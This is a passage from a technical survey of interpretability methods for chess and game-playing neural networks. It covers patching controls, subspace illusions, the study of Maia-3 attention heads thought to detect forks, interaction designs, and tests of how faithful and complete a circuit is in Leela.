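This result has more than one possible explanation. In the toy case, the directions for A and B are nearly parallel (a cosine of 0.98), and B's effect comes entirely from its overlap with A. The pin direction's effect can't come from the alignment direction in this way, because the two hardly overlap. It could come from overlap with the direction for some third property, such as general danger to the king. Both directions could also be real causes, since information about lines to the king is useful for choosing moves.

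The placebo result therefore shows that a large effect on value isn't specific to pins, so the size of the effect is poor evidence that the network uses them. The network may still use pins, and a more specific prediction would help test this. If it does, artificially adding a pin should mainly raise the value of moves that attack the pinned piece, while adding alignment without a pin should not.

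The second control was to score every legal move after the patch. The recommended move rarely changed, even though the favored value bucket changed much more often. If the network predicts winning chances of 62%, 55% and 51% for three moves, and a patch lowers each by 8 points, every prediction can land in a new bucket while the first move remains the best. This control weakens the case for attributing the move to the pin direction more than the first control does, because the direction mostly seems to change how good the network rates the position.

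The probe and the patch also worked best at different layers, both in the large network and in a version with 9 million parameters. Hazineh and colleagues saw something similar in Othello-GPT. A common shortcut is to patch only the layer where the probe is most accurate, but this can miss the layer where the feature has its effect.

### Choosing controls for a direction

Random directions are even weaker controls than the toy case suggests if the procedure moves the activation too little along them. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies when language-model agents ask for help. Its patch moves an activation to the other class's average along a chosen direction. Along a random direction, the two classes have almost the same average, so the patch barely changes the activation. The paper acknowledges that this control rules out faults in the patching procedure, but not the possibility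 that an equally large change in another direction would have the same effect.

The paper also uses a better control, a "style" direction that separates agents told always to ask from agents told never to ask. This direction captures the form of the output without the ambiguity that should prompt a question. In chess, a similar control for a pin direction might separate positions by material or king safety. These control directions lie in the part of activation space that the network normally uses, so later layers are likely to respond to them.

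Interventions can also show that an accurate probe has little influence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that most probes of a network playing this box-pushing puzzle were highly accurate but had little causal effect. The exception was the probe for the direction each box will move. It predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing along it strongly changed the network's behavior.

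In a more extreme case from language models, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tried to use a probe direction to steer how a model's reasoning responds to errors. Steering along this single direction never changed the type of behavior in 11,556 generations and did no better than four random directions, though one of the three types had too few examples to judge.

A model may still use a feature even if editing that feature doesn't change the move, because copies elsewhere or repair by later layers can hide the edit's effect. For example, edits to Othello-GPT fail when they cover too few layers, even though the model uses the board state.

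### Directions that wake a dormant part

A patch along a single direction can also mislead through the subspace-patching illusion, which can occur even if no correlated feature is involved. The toy case could also include a dormant unit D, which is 0 in every position but would raise the logit if it were active. The logit is then 3A + 3D, and B still has no effect.

Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between B and D, from a position where B is on into one where B is off. The two positions differ by (1, 0) in (B, D) coordinates. Projecting this difference onto the halfway direction gives (0.5, 0.5), so the patch sets D to 0.5 and raises the logit by 1.5. The direction also looks like a good detector of B, because the projection onto it increases whenever B is on. But D plays no part in any normal run, so the patch raises the logit through a connection that the network never uses.

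Patching the whole plane instead of the one direction reveals the problem, because it copies both B and D from the other position. B becomes 1, D stays at 0, and the logit doesn't change. The illusion is mainly a danger when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, since that search will find D where possible. Using the difference in means avoids this because D has the same average in both groups.

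Critics reply that, by this reasoning, nearly every successful patch would count as an illusion. Only some parts of an activation affect later layers, and a real feature spread over hundreds of neurons will usually include parts that do and parts that don't, so a direction isn't an illusion just because part of it has no effect. The choice of B and D as the "real" units is also somewhat arbitrary, because nothing in the network makes those axes more real than others.

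I find the reply convincing as a warning against the word "illusion" but it leaves the practical question open.

Whether the network uses the property depends on whether the part that later layers read also varies with it in ordinary positions. If D were 0.3 whenever B is on, patching the whole plane would raise the logit by 0.9. The network would then be using this route, and the patch along the halfway direction, which raises the logit by 1.95, would overstate a real effect.

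### Activations outside their normal range

In the dormant case, the patch gives D a value it never has on a real board. Any strong push along a direction risks doing the same, and the Sokoban experiments had this problem. Large edits could destabilize the network and cause random actions, while small ones could fail to produce the intended behavior.

One precaution is to take the new value from a real position. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for a transformer that fills in number grids with rows, columns and boxes. The network represents which digits each row, column and box already contains. The researchers took 300 grids and the same grids one step later, after the network had placed a digit. They then copied into the earlier grid only the components that mark this digit as present in the cell's row, column and box:

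$$x' = x_1 + \sum_S (\hat w_S \cdot x_2 - \hat w_S \cdot x_1)\, \hat w_S$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the earlier and later activations, and $\hat w_S$ is the probe's unit direction for the row, column or box. Patching layer 4 lowered the logit for placing the digit by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The network stopped favoring a placement that the edited information ruled out, as it should if it uses that information. Each component's value comes from a real run, but its combination with the rest of the earlier activation is still artificial.

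Reporting the effect of a push at several strengths also helps. *Human Interventions as Labels* gives its main results for a push beyond the average of the target class, and also lists the results at the average. An effect that appears at the average is relevant to normal behavior, but one that needs a push three times as far shows only that the network can respond to the direction. Unusual inputs aren't always a problem, though, since Othello-GPT gave the right legal moves for boards that can't occur.

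### Causal graphs without interventions

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, take a different approach and infer causes from attention alone. They treat the moves of a game as variables $X$ in a linear causal model, in which each move is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise $U$:

$$X = GX + U, \qquad X = (I - G)^{-1} U$$

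The matrix $G$ contains the direct influences, and $(I - G)^{-1}$ also includes influences that pass through other moves. Attention has a similar form, since its output is a matrix of weights times a matrix of values. Rohekar and colleagues therefore take the attention matrix $A$ of a head in the last layer, divide each row by its diagonal entry, and use the result in place of $(I - G)^{-1}$. If a move's attention weight is 0.6 on itself and 0.3 on an earlier move, the earlier move's influence on it is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.

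The analysis uses this matrix to calculate how the moves should covary, then builds a causal graph by testing which pairs become independent once other moves are held fixed. In one Othello game, the third move was possible only because the first had flipped a certain disc, and the graph has an arrow from the first to the third. The graph also shows that the fourth move depended on both of the first two.

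Tests of this idea gave random legal games to networks trained on real games. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when the tests produced a clear graph. This links attention to legality, but both could depend on something else, such as how familiar the sequence is.

The graph's arrows connect moves in a game, so even a correct graph would not show which heads or features produced the next move. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures associations, which are on the first rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, below interventions. Inferring causes from associations requires assumptions, including that the attention matrix plays the role of $(I - G)^{-1}$. Some of Leela's heads keep a bishop pattern after the bishop has gone, which is a reason to doubt this, at least in chess. Researchers could test the graph directly by setting the attention behind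 an arrow to zero and checking whether the predicted move changes.

### From results to claims

The same finding can support a weak claim and fail to support a stronger one. For the patterns in this section, the strongest reasonable claims are:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe works equally well on trained and untrained networks | The input already provides the information |
| A probe works only on the trained network and fails on random labels | Training made the property readable at that layer |
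| The probe is accurate, but edits work only at earlier layers | The information remains after the network has used it |
| Removing a feature changes later moves but not the next one | The feature serves later predictions |
| A direction beats random directions but not a related placebo | The output responds to the direction, but not specifically to the property |
| A patch changes the value prediction but not the top move | The direction affects the evaluation more than the choice |
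| Patching one direction has an effect, but patching the space around it has none | The patch probably activated a dormant route |
| The effect appears only beyond the normal range | The network can respond to the direction, but may not normally do so |
| An edit produces exactly the moves that the edited board allows | The network uses the represented board, or something closely tied to it |
| Attention yields a causal graph, with no intervention | A hypothesis about which moves depend on which |

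## Working out what a causal head or neuron does

Removing a part of a system can show that the part matters but still suggest the wrong function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a chip whose workings engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early video game console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. From the ablation alone, a researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* is specific to that game, but it is actually part of something simple, such as a circuit that adds numbers.

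In a 2026 study of Maia-3, researchers mislabeled an attention head in much the same way, then ran tests that revealed the mistake.

### A head that seemed to detect forks

A fork is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. When a knight forks the king and queen, the opponent must respond to the check, and the knight then takes the queen. Litman, working independently, looked for such forks in the smallest Maia-3 model, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers with eight heads each. The results appeared in summer 2026 as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, without peer review.

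The first step used the logit lens. Litman read the fork's logit at 18 points between the input and the output, and noted where it first passed a somewhat arbitrary threshold of 2.5. In about 92% of forks this happened right after the attention of layer 5 (counting from 0). A fork that wins the queen is nearly always the best move, so layer 5 might simply be where the model settles on a move. To check this, Litman repeated the measurement for the second-best move, and for the same knight move on boards without one or both of the threats:

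| Move | First passes the threshold after layer 5's attention |
|---|---|
| Knight fork | 92% |
| Same move, queen removed (check only) | 70% |
| Same move, king relocated (queen attack only) | 32% |
| Same move, neither threat | 6% |
| Model's second-best move | 18% |

The check-only move was the model's first choice in just 34% of positions, so layer 5 isn't only where the chosen move emerges. The other comparisons are weaker than they look. A move with a low final logit may never pass a fixed threshold, so the 6% partly reflects that low logit. The second-best move can also be made by any piece, whereas every fork in the sample is a knight move.

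A later preprint, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), avoids the first problem by marking where a logit passes 75% of its final value.

Next, ablating head 5 in layer 5 (L5H5) by removing its output lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27 between positions. No other head in that layer changed it by more than 0.14. Removing L5H5's output stopped the fork from being the top move in 62 of 100 positions, while doing the same to any other head in the layer had this effect in at most 11. Litman's announcement of the software behind the study gives the drop as 2.78, a difference small enough to come from using a different sample.

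This is strong evidence that L5H5 matters for knight forks, and part of its attention also follows the pattern of a knight's move. But all the forks were knight moves, so the results couldn't show whether the head responds to the fork or to the knight, and calling it a "fork detector" would go beyond the evidence.

### Tests that the fork detector failed

The posts report each effect as the logit after ablation minus the logit before it. A negative number means the move lost score without the head, so the head had supported it. A positive number means the head had suppressed the move. (This is the opposite sign from the total effect defined at the start.)

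Litman (2026), in *Fork around and find out part 3*, first tested L5H5 on the same tactic with a different piece. Over 250 positions in which a pawn forks the king and queen, removing L5H5 changed the fork's logit by only +0.10 on average. If the head detected forks in general, removing it should have lowered the logit substantially.

The next test kept the knight and changed the threat. Litman collected "hollow" attacks, which are knight moves that attack a piece without forcing the opponent to respond, with 400 examples for each type of target:

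| Target of the hollow attack | Change in the logit without L5H5 |
|---|---|
| Pawn | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Bishop | −0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Rook | +0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Queen | +0.56 ± 0.03 |

The head suppresses hollow attacks on queens the most and slightly supports hollow attacks on pawns. In one position where a knight's attack on the queen was strong, the change was −1.13, so attacking a queen is not enough for the head to support a move.

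The third test sorted knight moves into four groups by quality and by whether they make a threat. A "good" move is the model's first choice, and a "bad" move is outside its top ten and has a probability of at most 2%. An "attacking" move creates a new attack on a piece that is undefended or worth more than the knight, and a "quiet" move creates no new attack. The sample excludes captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

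| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bad | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

(The ± values are standard errors. The post's text identifies the two bad cells, and the good ones follow the order in which it lists the means.)

Litman now interprets L5H5 as grading knight moves. In this interpretation, the head supports moves that create a real threat, especially a fork of king and queen, and suppresses pointless ones, such as moving a knight off a key central square for no reason. Litman renames the head a "knight move auditor".

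### Is the new name secure?

The new name fits the results better than "fork detector", but *Fork around and find out part 3* goes too far in treating the question as settled.

The emphasis on pointless moves is a problem because bad quiet moves may have the largest positive value in the table only because two separate effects, low quality and the absence of a threat, add up. Among good moves, the value for quiet moves is 0.37 higher than for attacking ones. Adding this difference to the value for bad attacking moves gives a prediction of 0.64 for bad quiet moves. The measured value is 0.78, and the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.10. The table therefore gives little reason to think that the head responds to pointlessness beyond these two effects.

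The definition of "good" is a bigger problem because it comes from the model's own policy, which already includes the head's contribution. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this circular analysis in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. Sorting data by a criterion related to the outcome can itself produce a difference between the groups.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the rest of the network gives them logits with a standard deviation of 2. The head then adds random noise, unrelated to chess, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. That is about the spread implied by the standard error for hollow queen attacks. Moves that the noise happens to raise are more likely to rank first. If both distributions are normal, the top move gets about +0.35 from the head on average, and moves outside the top ten get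 about −0.09. Ablating the head would therefore lower the logits of "good" moves by about 0.35 on average and raise those of "bad" moves by about 0.09.

The −0.30 for good quiet moves could therefore be entirely circular. The +0.78 for bad quiet moves and the effect on forks are far too large to be explained this way, so there is better evidence that the head suppresses some knight moves than that it supports good quiet ones.

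An independent engine such as Stockfish could define move quality instead. This would also separate strong moves from popular ones, because Maia-3's first choice is the likeliest human move, which isn't always the strongest. A head that makes unpopular knight moves less likely isn't necessarily responding to their quality.

The test with hollow attacks has a definition problem too. Its search included attacks on defended pieces, but even a defended queen has to move away from a knight's attack, because a knight is worth much less. Under the third test's definition of "attacking", every new knight attack on a queen is a real threat. Knight moves that attack a queen and still count as non-forcing may be poor moves, for example because the opponent can capture the knight. The differences between queen, rook, bishop and pawn could then reflect the quality of the moves, which the test didn't control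 for.

Whether a head "supports" or "suppresses" a move also depends on the choice of zero ablation. If L5H5 lowers the average knight move by 0.5, a bad attacking move, at +0.27, does better than average. Differences between the table's cells don't have this problem, so they are safer to interpret than the signs.

L5H5 may instead only carry information between squares a knight's move apart, and later layers may use that information to judge the move. Without the head, the model would distinguish less well between knight moves, so good ones would lose score and bad ones would gain. This could produce the same signs. Splitting the head's effect into direct and indirect parts would help separate the two explanations. A large direct effect would mean that the head itself writes something like a grade to the squares the policy head reads. An effect that mostly passes through later components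 would fit the simpler explanation that the head only carries information.

### Other ratings and other stages of the game

The forum study used only high ratings, and a head's contribution can change a lot with the rating. In the preprint, Litman removed each of the 128 heads of the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. One head in layer 2 contributed a fairly constant 0.5 to 0.75 logits to forks by all four pieces studied (pawn, bishop, knight and rook). Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, they accounted for 30% of the summed effects of all heads.

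Litman describes L5H2 as attending along knight moves, often from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could fork it. This description is based on a picture of the head's attention in a single position. The small model's head also had a knight-shaped attention pattern, but it turned out not to detect forks in general. L5H2 therefore needs the tests used on that head, with other pieces and with quiet knight moves, before it is labelled a fork detector.

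A head can also change its behavior during a game. Monroe and colleagues show a head in a large Leela network whose geometric bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mostly king movement later. A name based on middlegame positions could therefore be wrong for endgames.

### Is a fork more than a check and an attack?

The boards with one threat or none can also show whether the model treats a fork as more than two separate threats. The method keeps the knight move fixed and measures its logit $z$ on all four boards. This is a factorial design, because it includes every combination of the two factors. The *interaction term* is

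$$I = z_{\text{fork}} - z_{\text{check only}} - z_{\text{queen attack only}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for the fork, 3 for the check alone, 2 for the queen attack alone, and 1 for the board without threats. Compared with the board without threats, the check adds 2, the queen attack adds 1, and the fork adds 3. The effects of the two threats add up, so $I = 4 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 0$. If the fork's logit were 6, the interaction would be 2, which is the extra score the model gives only when both threats are present.

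The last term is easy to forget. In the comments on *Watch a chess transformer think*, which introduced an early version of the software, the author compares the fork's logit with the sum of the logits for the two single threats and finds them roughly equal. In the example, the effects of the two threats add exactly, but the sum of their logits is 5 and the fork's logit is 4 because the sum counts the move's basic score of 1 twice.

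Brain-imaging research uses the same kind of design. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* presents interaction designs as an alternative to subtracting one condition from another, because they test whether one task influences another.

In the small Maia-3 model, Litman found an interaction near zero through most of the network and about 1.5 logits at the end. Litman concludes that the model mostly assembles a fork from its parts. The late increase deserves more weight than this suggests, since adding 1.5 to a move's logit multiplies its odds by about 4.5 if the other logits stay the same. The increase would also make sense in chess, because a check alone may achieve nothing and an attacked queen can usually move away, but the two threats together win the queen. Litman is unsure whether the increase is significant and gives no error range for it.

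An interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the log-odds of the move are 1 for the fork, −1 for the check alone, −2 for the queen attack alone and −4 for neither. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but the corresponding probabilities are 73%, 27%, 12% and 2%, which give an interaction of 36 percentage points. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Log-odds seem the best choice here, because adding the same amount to every move's logit on one of the four boards would distort $I$ if it were computed from plain logits, but wouldn't affect the log-odds.

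These results concern the model's score for the move. Measuring L5H5's contribution would require removing the head on all four boards and putting its four effects into the same formula. A clearly negative result would mean that the head supports forks beyond what it does for checks and queen attacks separately. The posts don't seem to report this test, and without it the new name doesn't explain why L5H5 supports good attacking moves by 0.67 on average but forks by nearly 3. The table of good and bad moves leaves out checks, so it can't show whether the check explains the difference. L5H5 may well respond specifically to knight forks after all.

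The preprint offers a hint about the larger model, but the measure is hard to interpret. For each type of move, Litman calculates the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of the effect of removing each one. Between ratings 700 and 2500, this average moves deeper by 0.86 layers for knight forks, 0.40 for checks alone and 0.34 for queen attacks alone. The fork's shift exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.12. The comparison leaves out boards with neither threat, and since quiet moves also shift deeper, adding that term would probably increase the surplus. But there's no clear reason why shifts in an average layer number should add up, even if the model computes the two threats separately.

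### Planning the tests before naming the head

The false start came from testing many examples of one kind. A *contrast set* instead contains groups of examples that differ in one respect at a time, chosen so that competing explanations predict different results. For L5H5, the explanations make these predictions, where minus means that removing the head lowers the move's score:

| Explanation | Knight fork | Pawn fork | Good quiet knight move | Bad quiet knight move |
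|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects forks | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Detects forcing moves | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Supports all knight moves | − | 0 | − | − |
| Grades knight moves | − | 0 | − | + |
| Measured | −2.94 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.78 |

All four explanations predict the same sign for knight forks, so testing thousands more knight forks wouldn't have distinguished between them. Pawn forks rule out the first two explanations, and bad quiet knight moves rule out the third. The fourth matches every column, but Litman formulated it after seeing most of these results, so it still needs to be tested on new predictions. If it is right, L5H5 should strongly suppress knight moves that lose the knight, which the sample excluded as blunders, and have almost no effect on bad quiet bishop moves. In the figures the post gives, only the pawn forks support the claim that L5H5 handles only knight moves.

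A reasonable procedure for naming a head is:

1. **Write down the competing explanations and their predictions.** Include a limit below which an effect counts as zero, such as 0.2 logits.
2. **Vary the piece, the motif, the threat and the quality of the move separately.** Some combinations can't exist, since a fork of king and queen is never quiet, so several small factorial designs are more practical than one large one.
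3. **Include positions where the explanation predicts no effect.** For a knight head, these could be strong rook moves and pointless bishop moves.
4. **Change as little as possible between conditions.** In the preprint, Litman compares the fork with other moves on the same board and chooses each move once, at a rating of 1500, so that the comparison doesn't change as the rating rises.
5. **Define the groups without using the model's output.** Chess rules can identify forks and threats, and an independent engine can rate the moves.
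6. **Develop the search rules on one set of games and test on another.** Litman revised the rules along the way, for instance after noticing that they might miss discovered checks (where a piece moves and opens another piece's line to the king).
7. **Test the differences and interactions directly.** As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another don't show that the groups differ.

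The same steps work for a neuron. Because a neuron has a single activation on each square, an explanation can predict where it should be active as well as what ablating it should do. The first prediction can be checked before any ablation. A neuron's activations and its effect on move scores can suggest different roles, as with the Othello-GPT neurons that detect legal moves but lower those moves' scores.

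Interactions need more data than simple differences. If effects vary between positions with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, a difference of 0.2 logits between two groups reaches three standard errors with about 160 positions in each group. An interaction of the same size needs about 320 positions in each of four groups, because the variances of all four group means add.

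## Checking whether the parts found explain the move

An explanation of a move is usually a list of heads, neurons or features. The list can omit half of what determined the move even if every item on it is a real cause and correctly labeled. Testing the list as a whole therefore requires different experiments from testing each item.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of language models, credits Wang and colleagues (2022) with three standards for a circuit. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the network's behavior when everything else is ablated, *complete* if nothing outside it can do the same job, and *minimal* if it contains nothing superfluous.

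*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns the first two into numbers. Let $m(C)$ be the move's lead over a rival when only the circuit $C$ works normally, $m(M)$ the lead in the whole network, and $m(\emptyset)$ the lead when everything is ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but measured with the circuit removed and the rest of the network kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose a move leads by 4 logits in the whole network, by 3.5 with only the circuit, by 1.5 without the circuit, and by 0 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is high, at 3.5/4 = 0.88, but completeness is 1.5/4 = 0.38, which means more than a third of the lead remains without the circuit.

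Minimality has several definitions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the share of the network's connections that the circuit contains. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) requires that removing any single part change the performance by at least a set amount. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can pass this second test and still contain parts it doesn't need, because removing either of two parts may break the circuit while removing both does not. For example, if three parts add 3, 2 and −2 to a logit, removing either of the last two shifts the logit by 2, but removing both leaves it at 3.

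The basic tests are to keep only the named parts and to remove only the named parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list two versions of each, which look like this in chess:

| Board | Activations to replace | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Those outside the circuit, with corrupted values | The move keeps its score |
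| Clean | Those inside the circuit, with corrupted values | The move loses its score |
| Corrupted | Those inside the circuit, with clean values | The move gains its clean score |
| Corrupted | Those outside the circuit, with clean values | The move's score stays low |

The third row is an easier test than the first because it sets the circuit's parts directly to their clean values, which can then affect the move through connections outside the circuit. In the first row, the clean board can affect the move only through the circuit.

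A third kind of test is to predict the effects of untried interventions. *DifFRACT* (2026) does something similar for an image generator. The researchers used a graph of the generator's features to calculate how strongly each feature should influence the others, then ablated features in the original model and measured the effects. The predicted and measured effect sizes had an average rank correlation of 0.68. That is a decent result, but the comparison uses absolute values, so it wouldn't reveal a prediction with the wrong sign.

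In chess, a researcher could write down the expected effect of each intervention before running it, and test on positions that weren't used to find the circuit. If head L12H12 matters because it carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's, zeroing its attention weight between those squares should lower the first move's score in new puzzles that depend on the third move, and have little effect in puzzles that don't. The flipping rules for Othello-GPT looked convincing in individual traces but failed a test of this kind.

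### The score depends on the ablation

Suppose a move's lead of 3.5 logits comes from two heads. Head A adds 2.0 in this position and 0.3 on average, while head B adds 1.5 here and 1.4 on average. The proposed circuit contains only head A.

| Ablation | Lead with only A | Lead with everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0/3.5 = 0.57 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7/1.8 = 0.94 |

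With mean ablation, B keeps nearly all of its contribution, so leaving it out of the circuit hardly matters.

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. Others include the size of the parts, the tokens to ablate, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only some of its connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two with the same method. Testing by components is more lenient than testing by connections. If a circuit contains the connection from one head to another, a test by components also lets the first head's output reach every later part of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore uses the stricter test by connections for its main result.

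Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often a faithfulness score picks the wrong circuit. They took published circuits from language models and exchanged some of their parts to make many variants of the same size. For each pair of variants, they called the better one the circuit that more often gave the right output on new prompts, which usually meant the full model's own answer. They then checked which of the two had an output distribution closer to the full model's on a separate set of prompts. The score preferred the worse circuit in this share of pairs:

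| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year than the one given | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the task with years, the score under zero ablation was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit. When it ranked the circuits wrongly, the higher-ranked one was worse by 26 percentage points on average.

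The comparison in this table favors resampling, because Geng and colleagues also use it to decide which circuit is better. Part of the gap between the columns may therefore show only that different ablations favor different circuits. That can't explain the errors in the resampling column, which rise to between 13% and 24% for circuits found by automatic methods. Researchers actually choose between circuits of this kind, so a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one explanation.

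Repeating the main tests with another replacement is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this, first using zeros and then means. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it replaces an activation with one from any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a feature means "own bishop covers this square", its value from another board where the bishop covers that square should work just as well. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

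Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model, while a random set did much worse. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. For a chess move, a score well above 1 would mean the explanation covers the reasons for the move but not those against it.

### When one part covers for another

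Let a move's score be $\max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$. Removing a part sets it to 0:

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The three standards conflict here. The circuit $\{a\}$ is faithful and minimal, but it isn't complete, because removing $a$ doesn't lower the score. The circuit $\{a, b\}$ is faithful and complete, but by the usual test it isn't minimal, because removing either part alone doesn't lower the score. Testing each part again after removing its backup resolves the conflict. With $b$ gone, removing $a$ lowers the score by 1.

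In this formula, $b$ is active all along. A backup in a transformer may instead respond only when another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model makes a later one compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so would encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair after the ablation of single heads in several model families, mostly in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

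Self-repair doesn't require a backup that takes over the job. A head that suppresses a move may simply have less to suppress once a supporting head is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later component makes up for a loss. If a component contributes $x_c$ before the ablation and $y_c$ afterwards, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair in GPT-2's indirect-object task. Normalization can also contribute by rescaling the remaining outputs, and this effect could be considerable in Leela, which has 30 normalizations.

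The same GPT-2 task shows how much testing single parts can miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads that mainly supply the correct name lowers that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

To find dormant backups, they ablate each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main set $S$, and compare the sizes of the two effects:

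$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \text{effect}(u)$$

An irrelevant head has little effect either time, so its score is near zero. A dormant backup has an effect only the second time. This score ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so general disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

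The method needs a main set to start from. In the formula with $\max(a, b)$, neither part stands out alone, so a researcher would have no reason to choose $a$. Testing all pairs solves this. T82 has 360 heads, so there are 64,620 pairs, and testing them for one puzzle would take about four minutes at the speed of the original patching experiments. Testing all groups of three would take more than eight hours.

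Leela may have a backup of this kind. Sandmann and colleagues studied 2,068 puzzles in which the third move has been shown to matter and the second-last layer ranks the winning move first. They zeroed the attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. The second-last layer then no longer ranked the winning move first in 29.9% of the puzzles. Zeroing the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well raised the share to 44.4%, while zeroing the largest other attention weight in each head instead gave only 7.5%. They conclude that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12.

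The joint effect alone doesn't prove that one head backs up the other, because zeroing two independent heads would also do more damage than zeroing either one. If zeroing the L13H3 weight alone removed the move in about 21% of the puzzles, independent effects would give 44.4% for the pair. A rate clearly below 21% for L13H3 alone would suggest backup.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

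Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the logit lens ranks the winning move first at some earlier layer but Leela's final output prefers another move. They used filters like those of the original look-ahead study. They also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50%, so the network can follow the line once the first move is played. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

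Some of these early solutions could be luck. The lens reads 15 states before the final one, and a puzzle counts as solved early if any of them ranks the right move first. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and early layers often favor captures whether or not they are good.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles usable for this test, patching the third move's landing square lowered the winning move's log-odds further than 95% of the patches on random squares did. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, zeroing the weight in L12H12 still lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, although Leela plays another move even with the weight intact.

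So look-ahead usually works in these puzzles. It's less certain that the network had solved each of them, since patching shows only that the move's score depends on the third move. The clearest cases are those in which the right move still ranks first close to the output:

| State read by the lens | Winning move ranks first |
|---|---|
| After the second-last layer | 43.7% |
| After the last layer's attention | 63.4% |
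| Final output, after the last MLP | 0% (by definition) |

The last attention layer helps on balance, and the last MLP drops the solution in nearly two thirds of the puzzles. The zero follows from how the puzzles were selected, but that selection doesn't require so many solutions to remain until the last step.

Sandmann and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that Leela's training rewards the wrong move here, by running the search that produces its training targets on each puzzle. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits on average and visited it most in 99.4% of the puzzles, so training on these positions would have favored the solution. The second-last layer was also closer to the target than the final output in 77.5% of the puzzles.

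The last layer still helps overall. It raises the training loss on forgotten puzzles from 1.72 to 2.22 but lowers it on solved puzzles from 1.03 to 0.52. These changes are almost equal in size, so the layer lowers the average loss wherever solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones, and the collection contains nearly three times as many solved puzzles. In ordinary play, the layer raises the lens's rating by about 600 points. A layer that improves most moves could easily spoil some good ones without containing a special mechanism for suppressing them.

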